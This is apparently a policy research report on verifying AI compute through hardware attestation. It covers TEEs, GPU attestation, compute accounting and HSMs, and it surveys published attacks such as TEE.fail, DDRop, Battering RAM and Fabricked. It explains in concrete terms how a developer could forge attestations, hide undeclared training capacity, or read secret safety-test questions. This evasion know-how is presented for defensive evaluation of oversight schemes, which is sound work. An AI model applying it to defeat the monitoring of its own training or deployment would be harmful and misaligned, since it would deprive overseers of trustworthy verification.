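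Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, describe what they believe is the first system to do this for a CPU and a GPU together. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, too many to record individually, but each group of 32 normally executes the same instruction, so one entry per group is enough. The system also records which line of CPU code launched each GPU program, and with what settings. Without that link, an attacker could swap one approved GPU program for another without making either the CPU or the GPU record look abnormal. In a test, the system caught an attack that used a memory overflow to redirect a GPU program.

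The prototype is far from ready for use in a data centre. The researchers, most of them at Nvidia, ran it on a small board of the kind used in robots. Eight image-processing models ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when the system recorded GPU activity function by function, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it recorded every block of code. A developer might accept the smaller slowdowns for a short audit, but probably not for a training run. The verifier does not yet check the CPU's record, and a person has to inspect the GPU launches by hand. The method also cannot handle code compiled on the fly, which AI frameworks such as PyTorch sometimes use.

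A more basic problem for oversight is that the design assumes an honest operating system and GPU driver, and in a data centre both belong to the prover. The design also does not cover attacks that change only data inside the GPU. Two models with the same architecture run the same code on different weights, so their records could be identical.

### A correct hash of bad code

An overseer also has to know what the expected hash stands for. According to an essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, TPMs have recorded start-up hashes in millions of computers, but nobody built a system to distribute the correct values for comparison. The essay cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of IT leaders named checking attestations as their top challenge in adopting confidential computing.

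Even a correct reference hash identifies a compiled program, not the source code that a reviewer reads. If the developer compiled the program, the reviewer needs evidence that it came from that source. A reproducible build provides this evidence because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The reviewer can therefore build the program and compare its hash with the attested one.

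Reproducing a build exactly is hard because build tools often add details of the machine or the build time to their output, and Gloria Z notes that every tool and library has to be fixed to an exact version. A common substitute is a trusted build service, such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement of what it compiled. The overseer then has to rely on that service.

Meta could not offer a reproducible build at the time of the audit. Hess and colleagues found that staff compiled one start-up component by hand and fetched it from internal storage. They judged that a single engineer could have added malicious code that Meta's own security staff were very unlikely to discover. Meta has since automated its builds and says it is working towards reproducibility.

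A company might also show reviewers one version of its software and run another. A transparency log makes this difficult by keeping a public list of program hashes, where new entries can be added but old ones should never change. Users' devices won't connect to a machine running a program whose hash isn't listed. The company can still run bad code, but it has to publish the hash, and reviewers can ask to see the program behind it. Apple logs every production build of its Private Cloud Compute service and gives outsiders a research environment for checking its claims.

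WhatsApp's log, which the internet company Cloudflare maintains, had several weaknesses. Phones accepted entries from test logs that nobody monitored, and old entries never expired, so a malicious engineer could have brought back an old version with a known flaw. Meta fixed both problems, but it did not link the editions of the log to one another, so Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite its history. The auditors recommended including the hash of each edition in the next, much as a measurement register does. In its October 2026 paper, Meta still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party". An overseer would want linked editions, or would at least keep its own copy of each one.

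Reviewers can inspect only what a company releases. Meta offers its compiled programs to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts (a model's standing instructions) private. Gloria Z suggests that such secrecy may do little harm if the code is open, because weights and user messages are only numbers the code operates on. This argument is reasonable for privacy but weaker for safety, because whether a model will help somebody build a weapon depends largely on its weights, and a code review would not reveal it.

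Hashing secret files may not prove which model is running. Meta's hashes covered the contents of private files but not their names, so an engineer could have changed which file the machine treated as the model. Meta left this unresolved, replying that the private files contain no unmeasured code that could run. Gloria Z describes a similar problem with weights. If the scheme does not fix the order of the numbers, or hashes them too early while loading, two quite different models could share a hash.

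Developers may refuse to release even compiled training code. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer and verifier could compute the expected measurement together by simulating a correct start-up inside a TEE, so that the verifier learns the hash without seeing the code. The verifier would still need someone it trusts to read the code.

### The second virtual machine

Gloria Z points out that even if trusted reviewers have read everything and the measurement misses nothing, the machine's hypervisor could start a second virtual machine with a different model or no monitoring. The declared virtual machine's attestation would still be true. That virtual machine can't detect the second one, because the isolation that keeps the owner out also separates virtual machines from one another.

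The example of the 10,000-GPU site showed how little hidden capacity a violation needs. More generally, if a site has N GPUs that each perform r operations per second, and a fraction f of this capacity is undeclared, the time needed to reach a threshold of T operations is

t = T / (f × N × r)

If each GPU at that site performs 10^15 operations per second and 1% of capacity is undeclared, hidden work at full speed reaches 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Baker and colleagues report that training runs commonly achieve around half of the theoretical maximum, which would extend this to about 231 days. At a site with 100,000 GPUs running at full speed, the same 1% would need less than 12 days. To keep hidden work at the smaller site below the 10^24 threshold for a whole year, again at full speed, the overseer would have to account for about 99.7% of the site's capacity.

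### Accounting for the rest

The main proposed remedy is resource accounting, also called compute accounting, which extends the GPU-hour check on workload certificates. Scher and Thiergart would have the operator keep a register of what its chips did and show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. To check this, the verifier has to convert declared work into hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

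Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, and Baker and colleagues put its range at under 1% to around 90%. If the verifier assumes 45% but the developer has reached 50% without disclosing it, the declared work takes only 90% of the expected time. That leaves a tenth of the site's capacity free for hidden work, ten times the hidden share in the calculation above. If the verifier assumes 50% and an honest developer manages only 45%, a tenth of the capacity appears unaccounted for, and the developer is wrongly suspected of hiding work.

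A developer can also pad the register by declaring the same job twice, or by adding code for calculations it never runs. A verifier can look for duplicates, but Baker and colleagues consider the unused calculations harder to rule out.

Power meters provide a check that the operator's software cannot alter. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electricity drawn by a single Nvidia H200 and could identify the type of work. Training was especially recognisable from its weight-update step. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of these, a detector that had never seen that disguise caught training at least 99% of the time. The fourth evaded detection more often, and they do not claim to have tested every possible disguise.

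There is less evidence for whole sites. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for a concealed training run in the power draw of an entire data centre, but it uses simulated readings for lack of real ones. Power is also a rough guide to the number of operations. Baker and colleagues mention that throughput varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3, which is at least as large as the hidden share. Power readings are therefore better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. Network traffic could add similar clues. Cankaya and colleagues propose taps for this purpose, but their design does not cover undeclared machines.

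A memory challenge tests whether a GPU holds the model it is supposed to be running by requesting a quick calculation on the weights. An H100 reads its own memory more than 20 times faster than it exchanges data with the CPU, so a GPU that had to load the weights first would answer late. Baker and colleagues also suggest filling most of a cluster's memory with random data and asking for it back, which leaves little room for anything else. Either way, the verifier learns only what is in memory at the time of the test. A developer could keep the declared weights loaded and use the GPU's idle time for hidden work, and very frequent tests would disrupt honest work.

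The auditor can also test the register by rerunning a random sample of declared jobs, perhaps in a confidential virtual machine to keep the model and data private. If 1% of the entries are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however long the register is.

Rerunning an honestly reported job doesn't always reproduce its results exactly, because they depend on the type of chip and on small random effects. Baker and colleagues think this randomness can be controlled with little overhead for inference, but that a verifier may have to accept approximate matches for training. Training code could also contain tricks, such as copying finished weights out of the supposed training data instead of calculating them. Auditors also can't rerun undeclared jobs.

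These checks work better together, because someone who cheats has to keep the false figures consistent across all of them. But Gloria Z notes that research on TEE-based protocols has used a small model inside a CPU, and that the protocols still need to be tested on frontier models. The accounting alone could be off by several per cent, so 99.7% seems unachievable for now.

### Thousands of machines as one system

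A large training run uses thousands of machines, so the overseer needs to know that they formed one system and that no others took part. *C8s* (2026) describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers. Each server supplies combined evidence about its CPU and any GPUs, a central service checks it, and the servers communicate over connections that also depend on attestation. An overseer could in principle attest only the central service and let it check the rest. This would save a lot of work, but a flaw in the central service would affect the whole cluster.

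A system can be faulty even if every machine in it passes attestation. In WhatsApp's service, one virtual machine coordinates requests while others run models or filter the output. Hess and colleagues found that the coordinator did not check which kind of machine it had reached. Anyone who controlled the routing could have sent a request meant for the output filter to a summarising machine instead, and both machines would have passed attestation. Meta's machines now check each other's role as well as the hash.

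The members of a training cluster also change as technicians replace failed parts, so the list of members in a signed certificate can go out of date. Baker and colleagues suggest encryption or occasional challenges to show that the connections between members remain in place.

If each of the 12,500 servers in a 100,000-GPU run repeated its attestation every 72 minutes, as servers in Targon's network do, the overseer would receive 250,000 reports a day. If one in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, somebody would have to explain 250 false alarms a day.

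Systems like C8s and Targon's are also meant to protect a customer's own job, and the customer has little reason to care what the operator's other machines are doing. An overseer does care, but the operator decides which servers join the cluster.

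## Can the owner of a server forge its attestation?

Yes, the owner can forge attestations on the common server processors from Intel and AMD. In 2025 and 2026, academic researchers showed that somebody who controls an Intel server and can open its case can steal the key its attestations depend on, or make the processor sign a false measurement. The equipment costs less than $1,000. On AMD servers, researchers have forged reports using software alone. They also showed that a forged CPU statement can be paired with a genuine Nvidia GPU report from another computer, though they did not break the keys inside the GPUs.

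### Three attacks on server memory in 2025

A server processor keeps most of its working data in memory modules that plug into slots on the main circuit board. A TEE encrypts the data before it leaves the processor, but the wires to the modules are exposed on the board. An attacker can record or alter the traffic on those wires with an interposer, a small circuit that fits between a module and its slot.

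Attacks through the memory bus date back to at least 2020, when Lee, Jung and colleagues published *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. The processor encrypts the data it sends to memory but not the addresses, so they could work out what a protected program was doing from the addresses it used. Such attacks became cheaper in the autumn of 2025.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap, an interposer that reads memory traffic without altering it. They used it against Intel's SGX on third-generation Xeon server processors with DDR4 memory. According to Intel, the researchers matched encrypted values to the underlying data, and an attacker could use this method against SGX's attestation keys. The attacker has to install the device inside the server. The same team later built a version for the newer, faster DDR5 memory for under $1,000, so the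 DDR4 version presumably costs no more than that.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the universities of Birmingham and Durham developed Battering RAM. It also targets DDR4 servers, but its interposer can alter traffic as well as observe it. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that the attacker needs only brief access to the machine. The interposer behaves normally until the attacker switches it on, then redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls. The researchers used it to read SGX-protected memory at will and to break the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP on fully patched machines. Intel and AMD had already issued software fixes after BadRAM, a $10 attack by the same group, but these did not stop Battering RAM. According to KU Leuven, maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without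 leaving a trace.

The Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers then attacked servers with DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) cites earlier work that put the cost of tapping server memory at around $170,000. The researchers did it for less than $1,000 with outdated second-hand equipment and hobbyist tools. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected processors as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and the researchers also attacked AMD's Zen 5 generation. Besides access to the memory slot, the attacker needs control of the server's operating system, which an owner already has.

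In their most serious result, the researchers extracted the provisioning certification key from machines that Intel's own checks rated "UpToDate", the status for a processor with all its security fixes. Every Intel server processor that supports SGX or TDX has such a key. Intel certifies it, and it is then used to certify the keys that sign individual attestations. With the extracted key, the researchers certified attestation keys of their own and could sign an SGX or TDX report about any software, with no TEE running. A verifier would see a valid signature, an unbroken certificate chain and the best possible security status.

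The stolen key also works away from the machine it came from, so the owner could use one key to forge attestations for any number of nonexistent servers, unless the verifier noticed that they all had the same identity. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, points out that the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to a unique chip number. A verifier with a list of chip numbers could reject duplicates and unlisted chips, but it could not detect false statements signed with a key the owner had taken from a listed chip.

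The TEE.fail attack did not extract AMD's attestation key. Sakurai explains that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can reach them, whereas AMD uses a separate security processor on the chip. Chuang and colleagues did extract signing keys belonging to ordinary software inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. Zen 5 processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide it from someone reading the memory bus.

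### Same data, same ciphertext

The attacks worked because Intel and AMD had simplified their encryption to cover very large memories. If k is a key inside the processor, data p stored at address a becomes the ciphertext

c = E(k, a, p)

Because the formula includes the address, the same data encrypts to different ciphertext at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so if a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the wires twice. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption.

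An eavesdropper cannot decrypt c directly but can notice when it repeats. If the data has only a few possible values, the eavesdropper can work out which ciphertext stands for which value and read everything that follows. Software that uses a secret key often handles the key a few bits at a time, which produces data with only a few possible values.

With this formula, the processor also cannot tell old data from new. If an attacker arranges for last week's ciphertext to be at address a, the processor decrypts it without error. Engineers call the missing property freshness and the reuse of old data a replay.

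Intel used to provide both protections. SGX on personal computers mixed a value into the encryption that changed with every write, and Sakurai credits this for SGX's resistance to such attacks. But that version supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Chuang and colleagues say Intel switched to deterministic encryption to raise the limit to 1 TB for servers.

Some arithmetic shows why freshness is expensive at that size. A scheme that provides it gives each piece of memory a version number v that goes up with every write:

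c = E(k, a, v, p)

The processor needs the latest v for every piece, or an attacker could supply an old version number along with the old ciphertext. If it divides memory into 64-byte pieces and uses 8 bytes for each version number, the version numbers take up an eighth as much space as the data, which is 64 MB for 512 MB of memory but 128 GB for 1 TB. No processor can hold 128 GB on the chip, so it would have to store the version numbers in the same exposed memory and protect them with further version numbers, continuing upwards until a single number on the chip covers everything. If each number covers eight in the level below, 512 MB of memory needs eight levels and 1 TB needs twelve. Every read may then require several more before the processor can rely on the result, although keeping recently used numbers on the chip would avoid many of them.

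### Making the processor sign a false measurement

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) exploited the lack of freshness in *DDRop*, using a DDR5 interposer built from parts costing $159. The device can stop chosen writes from reaching memory, so the processor reads the old contents as if they were current. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made it easier to notice, but this device runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier ones could only read data.

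In part of the work, the researchers read the protected memory of a cloud customer's virtual machine, then restored everything they had changed so that the virtual machine showed no sign of tampering. They demonstrated this only in TDX's default mode. Newer Intel processors also offer a stronger mode, cryptographic integrity, which attaches a check value to stored data so that the processor can detect many alterations.

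The other part matters more for oversight, because here the attacker owns the virtual machine and wants to lie about it. The owner starts a virtual machine containing any software, then replaces its recorded launch measurement with that of an approved program. When a verifier asks for an attestation, Intel's trusted firmware signs the false measurement. This also works in the stronger mode, which stops one customer's virtual machine from interfering with another's but doesn't stop owners from altering the records of their own machines.

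An overseer can look for signs of key theft, such as the same chip identity appearing in two places. But a report forged with DDRop comes from the expected chip in the expected building, with the key still inside the chip, so a list of approved chips would not expose the forgery.

Doing this on a large scale would cost little. Fitting an interposer with $159 of parts to each of the 12,500 servers in a 100,000-GPU cluster would cost about $2 million, compared with roughly $3 billion for the GPUs at $30,000 each. At ten minutes per server, one technician could install them all in about a year, and an owner would need to modify only the servers it wanted to lie about. The attack doesn't require opening any chips, so Ansari's argument that even a state could not afford to open thousands of them doesn't apply. The $159 excludes research and assembly, but the researchers have published the design.

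DDRop also affects AMD's SEV-SNP, though SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact there as more limited.

### Forging AMD reports with software alone

In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, a different kind of attack that targets AMD servers. It requires control of the server's start-up firmware but no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that AMD's security processor sets up a table recording who may use each part of memory. The researchers found that malicious start-up firmware could prevent this while the system still reported success. An attacker could then read and change the memory of any confidential virtual machine on the server, or forge its attestation report. The attack succeeded every time on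 Zen 5 processors.

AMD responded with firmware updates for Zen 5 and the two generations before it. It had little choice, because its threat model already assumes that the owner may have tampered with the start-up firmware. But in September 2026, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack on the same internal network that also produced valid reports for software the attacker chose. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described a third software attack, which extracted the root seed for the attestation keys of an older AMD generation.

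Software flaws are easier for an overseer to counter than interposers, because the manufacturer can often repair them and the overseer can then refuse reports from machines with old firmware. But until a repair is available, an owner can exploit a flaw across a whole data centre without opening any servers. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, eight months before it became public. A prover with its own security researchers might have found it earlier and told nobody.

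### Why a forged CPU statement undermines the GPU's report

An Nvidia GPU signs its report with its own key, and an interposer on the CPU's memory does not affect that key. So the report is still good evidence about the GPU, but it does not show which CPU the GPU is working with.

Software inside the confidential virtual machine can link the GPU's report to the CPU by having the CPU sign a statement that covers the report. For example, *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes how Targon's network places Nvidia's report inside the part of the TDX quote that software can fill in, so that one CPU signature covers both. This design is sensible if the CPU's signature can be trusted, but anybody with a stolen Intel key can sign a quote with whatever they like in that space.

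Chuang and colleagues tested whether attestation could be forged on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running programs inside TDX. They presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and the check accepted it. They then ran two applications without TEE protection, one of them a chat interface for a language model, and still passed both the Intel and the Nvidia checks. Users of that chat service would have received cryptographic evidence that their messages were private, even though the operator could read all of them.

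The signed safety test described earlier would fail in the same way. The developer could sign a quote containing the agreed program's measurement, m, without running that program. It could invent a score and a transcript and combine them with the auditor's real nonce and the published hashes, and the auditor's recomputed d would match. The GPU report could come from an idle GPU in the next rack. Worse, the auditor would have released the key to the secret test questions to what it believed was a sealed virtual machine, so the developer could read the questions and train the next model on them.

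### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not dispute these findings. Intel says that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection against alteration or replay, when the attacker has physical access. It points out that it stated this limit in 2021 and does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public register of security flaws. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, because SEV-SNP is not meant to resist physical attacks. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop. SecurityWeek reports that Intel also urged customers to physically protect their devices.

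This is a reasonable position for the product they sell. Cloud customers mostly fear hackers and remote administrators, who cannot install an interposer remotely, and the cloud company has guards and its own reasons to catch a technician who tampers with a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and that rogue technicians, parts altered in transit and legal compulsion are all realistic ways for an attacker to get physical access. Confidential computing is indeed advertised that way, but for most customers the guards still reduce the risk considerably.

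In AI oversight the guards work for the prover, so securing the building relies on the party being checked. The closest existing parallel is in blockchain networks, where strangers run TEEs on their own premises and other users rely on the attestations. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, a system that assembles transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and showed that a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users undetected. The operators of such networks have a financial reason to cheat, and a developer close to a legal limit on training might have one too.

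Intel suggests that owners prove which machines they control. In the scheme Sakurai describes, an organisation signs certificates for the chips in its own buildings, so that a customer can tell a cloud company's server from one in a stranger's garage. Some blockchain networks have started to require evidence of location for the same reason. But an overseer already knows that the server belongs to the developer, and Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines, which here includes the developer.

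The defence works better if somebody other than the prover has physical control of the machine. A developer and an auditor could run a safety test on a server in a third company's data centre, provided that neither could persuade the company to cheat. The developer would then have to worry that the company might read its weights, because it would have the same access to a confidential virtual machine's memory that a dishonest prover would have had. Both sides might accept this for a test on one server, but a developer seems very unlikely to move a frontier training run out of its own data centre to satisfy an inspector.

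### What Intel can fix, and what it cannot

Intel cannot repair the memory encryption in processors it has already sold. It told the TEE.fail researchers that microcode, the low-level instructions a manufacturer can update after sale, cannot change the encryption engine. Battering RAM and DDRop likewise report that no software update removes the weakness they describe.

Owners of fifth-generation Xeon processors and some Xeon 6 models can turn on the cryptographic-integrity mode, which Intel recommends as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It should make it harder to redirect memory or substitute data. It doesn't provide freshness, meaning it can't detect when old data is replayed, and it doesn't stop anyone from passively observing memory traffic. An overseer might still insist on it, but DDRop showed that it doesn't stop owners from forging measurements of their own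 virtual machines.

Intel could also rewrite its signing software so that the secret key leaves fewer recognisable patterns in memory. That would help protect the provisioning key, but Chuang and colleagues showed that it would not be enough. They attacked Secret Network, a blockchain whose participants all share one master key inside SGX. Without forging an attestation, they took a private key directly from one participant's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. Any system that gives many machines the same secret has this weakness, because an attacker only needs to break into the least protected one. Every program with a secret would also need careful rewriting, including whatever software handled the auditor's questions.

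Intel's next design change may make attestations harder to forge. In October 2026 it announced that it would end SGX after its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel cited customer demand, not security, and promised "enhanced attestation mechanisms" without giving dates. TDX attestation currently depends on an SGX program to hold the provisioning key, so Intel will presumably have to hold the key some other way. If Intel kept it in memory inside the processor, an interposer could no longer reach it. Confidential virtual machines would still be exposed to eavesdropping on their data, and the change would not by itself prevent a false measurement of the kind DDRop produces.

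A full repair needs new memory encryption whose ciphertext changes on every write, even when the data does not. The processor would also have to detect any altered data, as well as old data that had once been valid. It would have to do this across a terabyte or more of memory without slowing the server so much that customers turn it off. Chuang and colleagues say that combining these goals needs further research, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. Even a successful design would leave memory addresses visible, as in the attack by Lee and colleagues, unless it hid those too. Old processors would also stay in service for years, and Intel plans to support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

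Manufacturers will build physical protection when customers pay for it. In November 2026 AMD announced versions of its Versal chips, which customers can reconfigure for specialised jobs, with a second layer of silicon that detects tampering and stops the chip from starting. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* says the intended buyers include defence, finance and data-centre networking companies. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD cautions that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. The extra layer protects the chip but not the wires to its memory, and AMD has not announced it for its server processors. It might be more useful in a guarantee processor or a modified network card, because either could keep its secrets on the chip.

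### How well researchers have tested the GPU itself

The 2025 interposer attacks on CPU memory do not carry over directly to data-centre GPUs such as the H100. These GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the manufacturer seals into the same package as the processor, leaving no slot for an interposer.

Most of the independent work on GPU memory concerns Rowhammer. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a row of cells. If a program activates one row very rapidly, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers have known about this in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, and in 2025 a team showed it on an Nvidia GPU for the first time. Punto Informatico's *Scoperti tre nuovi attacchi Rowhammer contro GPU NVIDIA* reports eight flipped bits in that study, against an average of 129 in one of three stronger attacks published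 in 2026.

One of the three is *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), an attack on the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with a cheaper kind of memory called GDDR6. A program with no special permissions altered the tables that control which program can use which part of GPU memory, and so gained access to all of it. It could copy other programs' cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. By changing a single instruction in one of Nvidia's mathematical libraries, the researchers cut the accuracy of AI models from as much as 80% to zero. They then took control of the whole computer.

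They had turned off error correction, which repairs flipped bits but slows the GPU by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory. This was realistic, since they found two cloud companies that rent out such GPUs with it off by default. Nvidia recommends turning it on. Sims, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, reports that a study by researchers at the University of North Carolina and Georgia Tech found that error correction slows the attacks without stopping them. Amir (2026), in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, reports that a September attack called GPUThor, also on workstation GPUs, casts further doubt on Nvidia's advice.

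None of these results breaks Nvidia's confidential computing. The A6000's generation lacks the confidential mode that oversight schemes rely on, and Lin and colleagues note that nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM. Punto Informatico reports that the three spring attacks do not work on the newest GPUs, but Lin and colleagues interpret Nvidia's security notice to mean that the Hopper and Blackwell generations may also be affected.

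If somebody does flip bits in HBM, they could change an instruction in GPU memory after launch without changing any signed hash. The GPU would still report correct firmware and the proper mode while a safety test ran on sabotaged code or a filter returned the answer its owner wanted. Error correction, which is standard in this class of GPU, would make the attack harder. The confidential mode also normally gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine, so a hostile program would first have to get inside that virtual machine.

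TEE.fail is the only one of these attacks that involves GPU confidential computing, and it bypassed the GPU by using a borrowed attestation report. Hess and colleagues examined how Meta used the GPU's report, and Asad and Grunseid measured only speed. CPU memory encryption looked adequate until people could test it with hobbyist equipment, so overseers still need published attempts to attack a current Nvidia GPU in confidential mode by people with the same physical access as a dishonest owner.

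## How well do hardware security modules resist attack?

The best hardware security modules (HSMs) resist physical attack much better than the server processors in the last section. Ross Anderson's group at Cambridge spent about five years attacking IBM's 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, and never found a way through its hardware. Most of the serious published attacks on top-end HSMs exploited the software that handles commands. An HSM is therefore a good place for an overseer to keep a signing key, but it will sign a false report if the computer connected to it sends one.

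### A few commands and an alarmed box

An HSM does a few jobs, such as generating a key or signing a hash, and keeps its keys in a small memory inside its own case. The host, the computer using it, can only send it commands, often through a standard interface called PKCS #11. A TEE, by contrast, protects whatever program its owner loads and uses gigabytes of memory in exposed slots. Someone attacking an HSM therefore has no memory slot for an interposer and usually has much less code to study.

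Banks drove the design of hardware security modules. In the 1970s Mikhail Atalla proposed a sealed box to manage cash-machine PINs, because banks doubted that ordinary operating systems could protect PINs from bank staff. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes how attackers and designers then responded to each other. Early modules kept their keys in static RAM, a type of memory that loses its contents without power, and ran the power supply through switches on the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys. But a maintenance engineer could disable the tamper sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

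By about 2000 the better makers had moved the batteries and other serviceable parts away from the core, which they set in hard epoxy resin. A patient attacker could still scrape the resin away and touch a probe to a chip, so high-end products added a sensor mesh. In the 4758 this was a plastic sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conducting tracks, set in a chemically similar material to make the tracks hard to find. Breaking a track made the module erase its keys. Cheaper barriers may not work so well. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov used laboratory chemistry to expose the live chip in a Vasco Digipass 270, a small security device that relied on wires in epoxy.

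Attackers can also use cold to extract a module's secrets. Below about −20°C, static RAM can hold its contents for several seconds after the power goes off, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen it can hold them for minutes. Somebody could freeze a module, cut it open and read the memory before it fades, so good modules have a temperature alarm. Shipping can set off this alarm, because aircraft holds can reach −40°C, and Anderson's group bought modules online that arrived dead. Designers must also guard against voltage changes, since a well-timed disturbance to the power supply can make a chip skip a security check. The 4758 filtered its power supply and had aluminium shielding inside the mesh to stop outsiders from reading its secrets from electrical signals.

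### What a certificate covers

Buyers cannot easily test a module's resistance to attack themselves, so most rely on FIPS 140-3, the American government's standard for cryptographic modules. Its requirements come from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Independent accredited laboratories test the modules, and a joint American and Canadian programme reviews the results, as NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) explains. At every security level, a laboratory checks that the module implements approved algorithms correctly, tests itself at start-up and can erase its keys. The levels differ mainly in their requirements for physical protection and user authentication.

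| Level | Body | Login | Temperature and voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production parts, or software alone | None required | No requirement |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Operator proves a role, such as administrator | No requirement |
| 3 | Strong case, and opening a cover erases the keys | Operator proves an individual identity | Sensors, or a laboratory test outside the normal range |
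| 4 | Sensors around the whole module that detect cutting from any direction and erase the keys | Identity, with more than one kind of proof | Sensors that react outside the normal range, and protection against deliberately caused faults |

Few products reach Level 4. The 4758 was the first commercial product to do so, under the original 1994 standard. Anderson describes a huge gap between Levels 3 and 4, since experts could often break Level 3 devices easily, and says many of the better products up to 2019 aimed somewhere in between. Some manufacturers have only recently reached even Level 3 under the current standard, FIPS 140-3. ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* reports that Thales's Luna T-Series became the first American-made HSMs to do so in July 2026.

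*FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, by the HSM manufacturer Utimaco, describes Level 4 as the only level meant for places where nobody can guarantee physical security. An overseer who has to leave an HSM in a data centre whose owner may want to cheat should therefore insist on Level 4.

The previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, is no longer used for new purchases. All remaining certificates moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). This did not weaken the modules, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* still supports their use in existing systems. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for American agencies, tells companies that keep using them to record that use as an open vulnerability.

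The replacements are arriving slowly. In July 2026 FedRAMP counted 614 modules fully certified under FIPS 140-3, with another 285 under review and 234 in laboratory testing. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that a public collection of the records held 854 by December. Only six of those are HSMs that support algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

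A certificate also applies only to one version of the firmware in one configuration. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* examined 415 validated modules and found that 324 (78%) had no recorded public update after their first validation. In a reply to the essay, Peter Hesse blames the rules, because a vendor that changes its code may have to pay for a new validation and wait a year or more. Owners also may not use the tested configuration. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) quotes a sales engineer at a large HSM vendor who said that over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-enabled modules turn FIPS mode off. That is one salesperson's estimate, but an overseer should still check the mode as well as the certificate.

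### Valid commands in the wrong order

Most owners of the 4758 ran IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA) on it, a banking program that determined which commands the host could send. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, May 2001) described a new family of attacks on such command interfaces. The attacker breaks the module's security rules by sending only valid commands, but in an order the designer didn't expect.

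University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes an attack by Mike Bond and Richard Clayton on a real 4758 security module. They could extract all of its program's DES and triple-DES keys, the kinds banks used to protect PINs, with about 20 minutes of access to the module, one employee's permission to combine parts of a key, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. IBM had meant this to be impossible unless several people conspired. But the program let one person alter a key while loading it, and it would export a strong key encrypted under a much weaker one, which the circuit board found by trying possibilities.

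The Level 4 certificate had not covered any of this. Finextra's *Students crack bank security systems* reports that a government agency had validated the physical security of such devices but not their software. In February 2002, nine months after Bond and Anderson's paper, IBM released a corrected version in which no single person could both change a key and confirm that it was correct. Customers could turn the corrections off to upgrade without changing their procedures.

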